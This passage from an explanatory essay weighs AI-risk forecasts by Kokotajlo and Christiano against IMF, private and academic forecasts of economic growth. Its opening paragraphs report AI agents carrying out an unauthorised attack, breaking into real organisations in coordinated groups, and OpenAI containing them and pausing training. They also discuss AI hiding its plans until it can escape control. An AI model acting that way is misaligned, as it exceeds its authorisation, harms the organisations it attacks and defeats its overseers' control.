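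If any unauthorised attack by AI agents counts as classic AI risk, dangerous behaviour came first, while the world economy was growing at about 3% a year. Kokotajlo expected that order, but his prediction was about the point of no return, and OpenAI could still contain its agents and pause its training. The attack is also consistent with Christiano's view, because he predicted a year of 10% growth before a catastrophe rather than before the first break-in, and he expected every dangerous system to have weaker predecessors. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that an AI would behave well until it could hide its plans completely, although people know only about the attacks they have detected.

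If the agents were only trying to do well on a test, neither faster growth nor dangerous behaviour had arrived by late 2026, and either could still come first. Kokotajlo's case would still gain some support, because the agents had the same abilities whatever their motives. They could break into real organisations and work together in their hundreds when the two leading AI companies' revenue was about a thousandth of world output. Christiano had imagined AI revenue in the trillions before AI could escape control. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would reach $1 trillion in a little under two years, at about the time OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

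Pauses make faster growth more likely to come before dangerous behaviour, because they delay more capable systems while firms keep adopting the models already on sale. But firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so pauses would have to last far longer than OpenAI's first, which lasted two weeks, to make much difference.

### What economists expect

Most economists expect no acceleration soon. The IMF forecasts growth in 2027 of 3.4% for the world and 2.3% for the US. Both forecasts assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) explains, so they don't cover the case where AI keeps advancing rapidly. The IMF's managing director expects AI to affect about 40% of jobs worldwide over time, by improving, downgrading or eliminating them. This is compatible with the growth forecasts, since AI can affect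 a job without taking over most of its tasks.

Private forecasters are somewhat more optimistic about the United States. The chief US economist at Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects higher growth in 2027 than most of his colleagues do, but also expects it to depend increasingly on investment in AI and defence, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). Most of that growth would still come from building things for AI, and it could reverse if investors lost confidence, which the IMF lists among the main risks to its forecast.

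The growth models that assume rapid progress in AI give much higher figures, but they make different assumptions about the remaining human work. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation lets displaced workers take up whatever tasks are left, while Korinek and Suh's fastest scenarios leave no task that only people can do. Wachter and Wachter infer their estimate of about 7% from how much companies are investing, without assuming anything about particular tasks.

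The IMF's forecast implies that AI will take over work slowly, though the IMF doesn't publish an assumption about how much. US productivity recently grew 2.1% a year, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, 0.5 points of that came from people getting better at their own tasks. With their elasticity of 0.3, the other 1.6 points mean that machines take over about 1.1% of the remaining human tasks each year (1.6% × 0.7). US growth of 2.3% in 2027 would require little change in that pace unless working hours grew much faster. By the same calculation, growth of 9% would require machines to take over about 6% of the remaining tasks each year (8.5% × 0.7).
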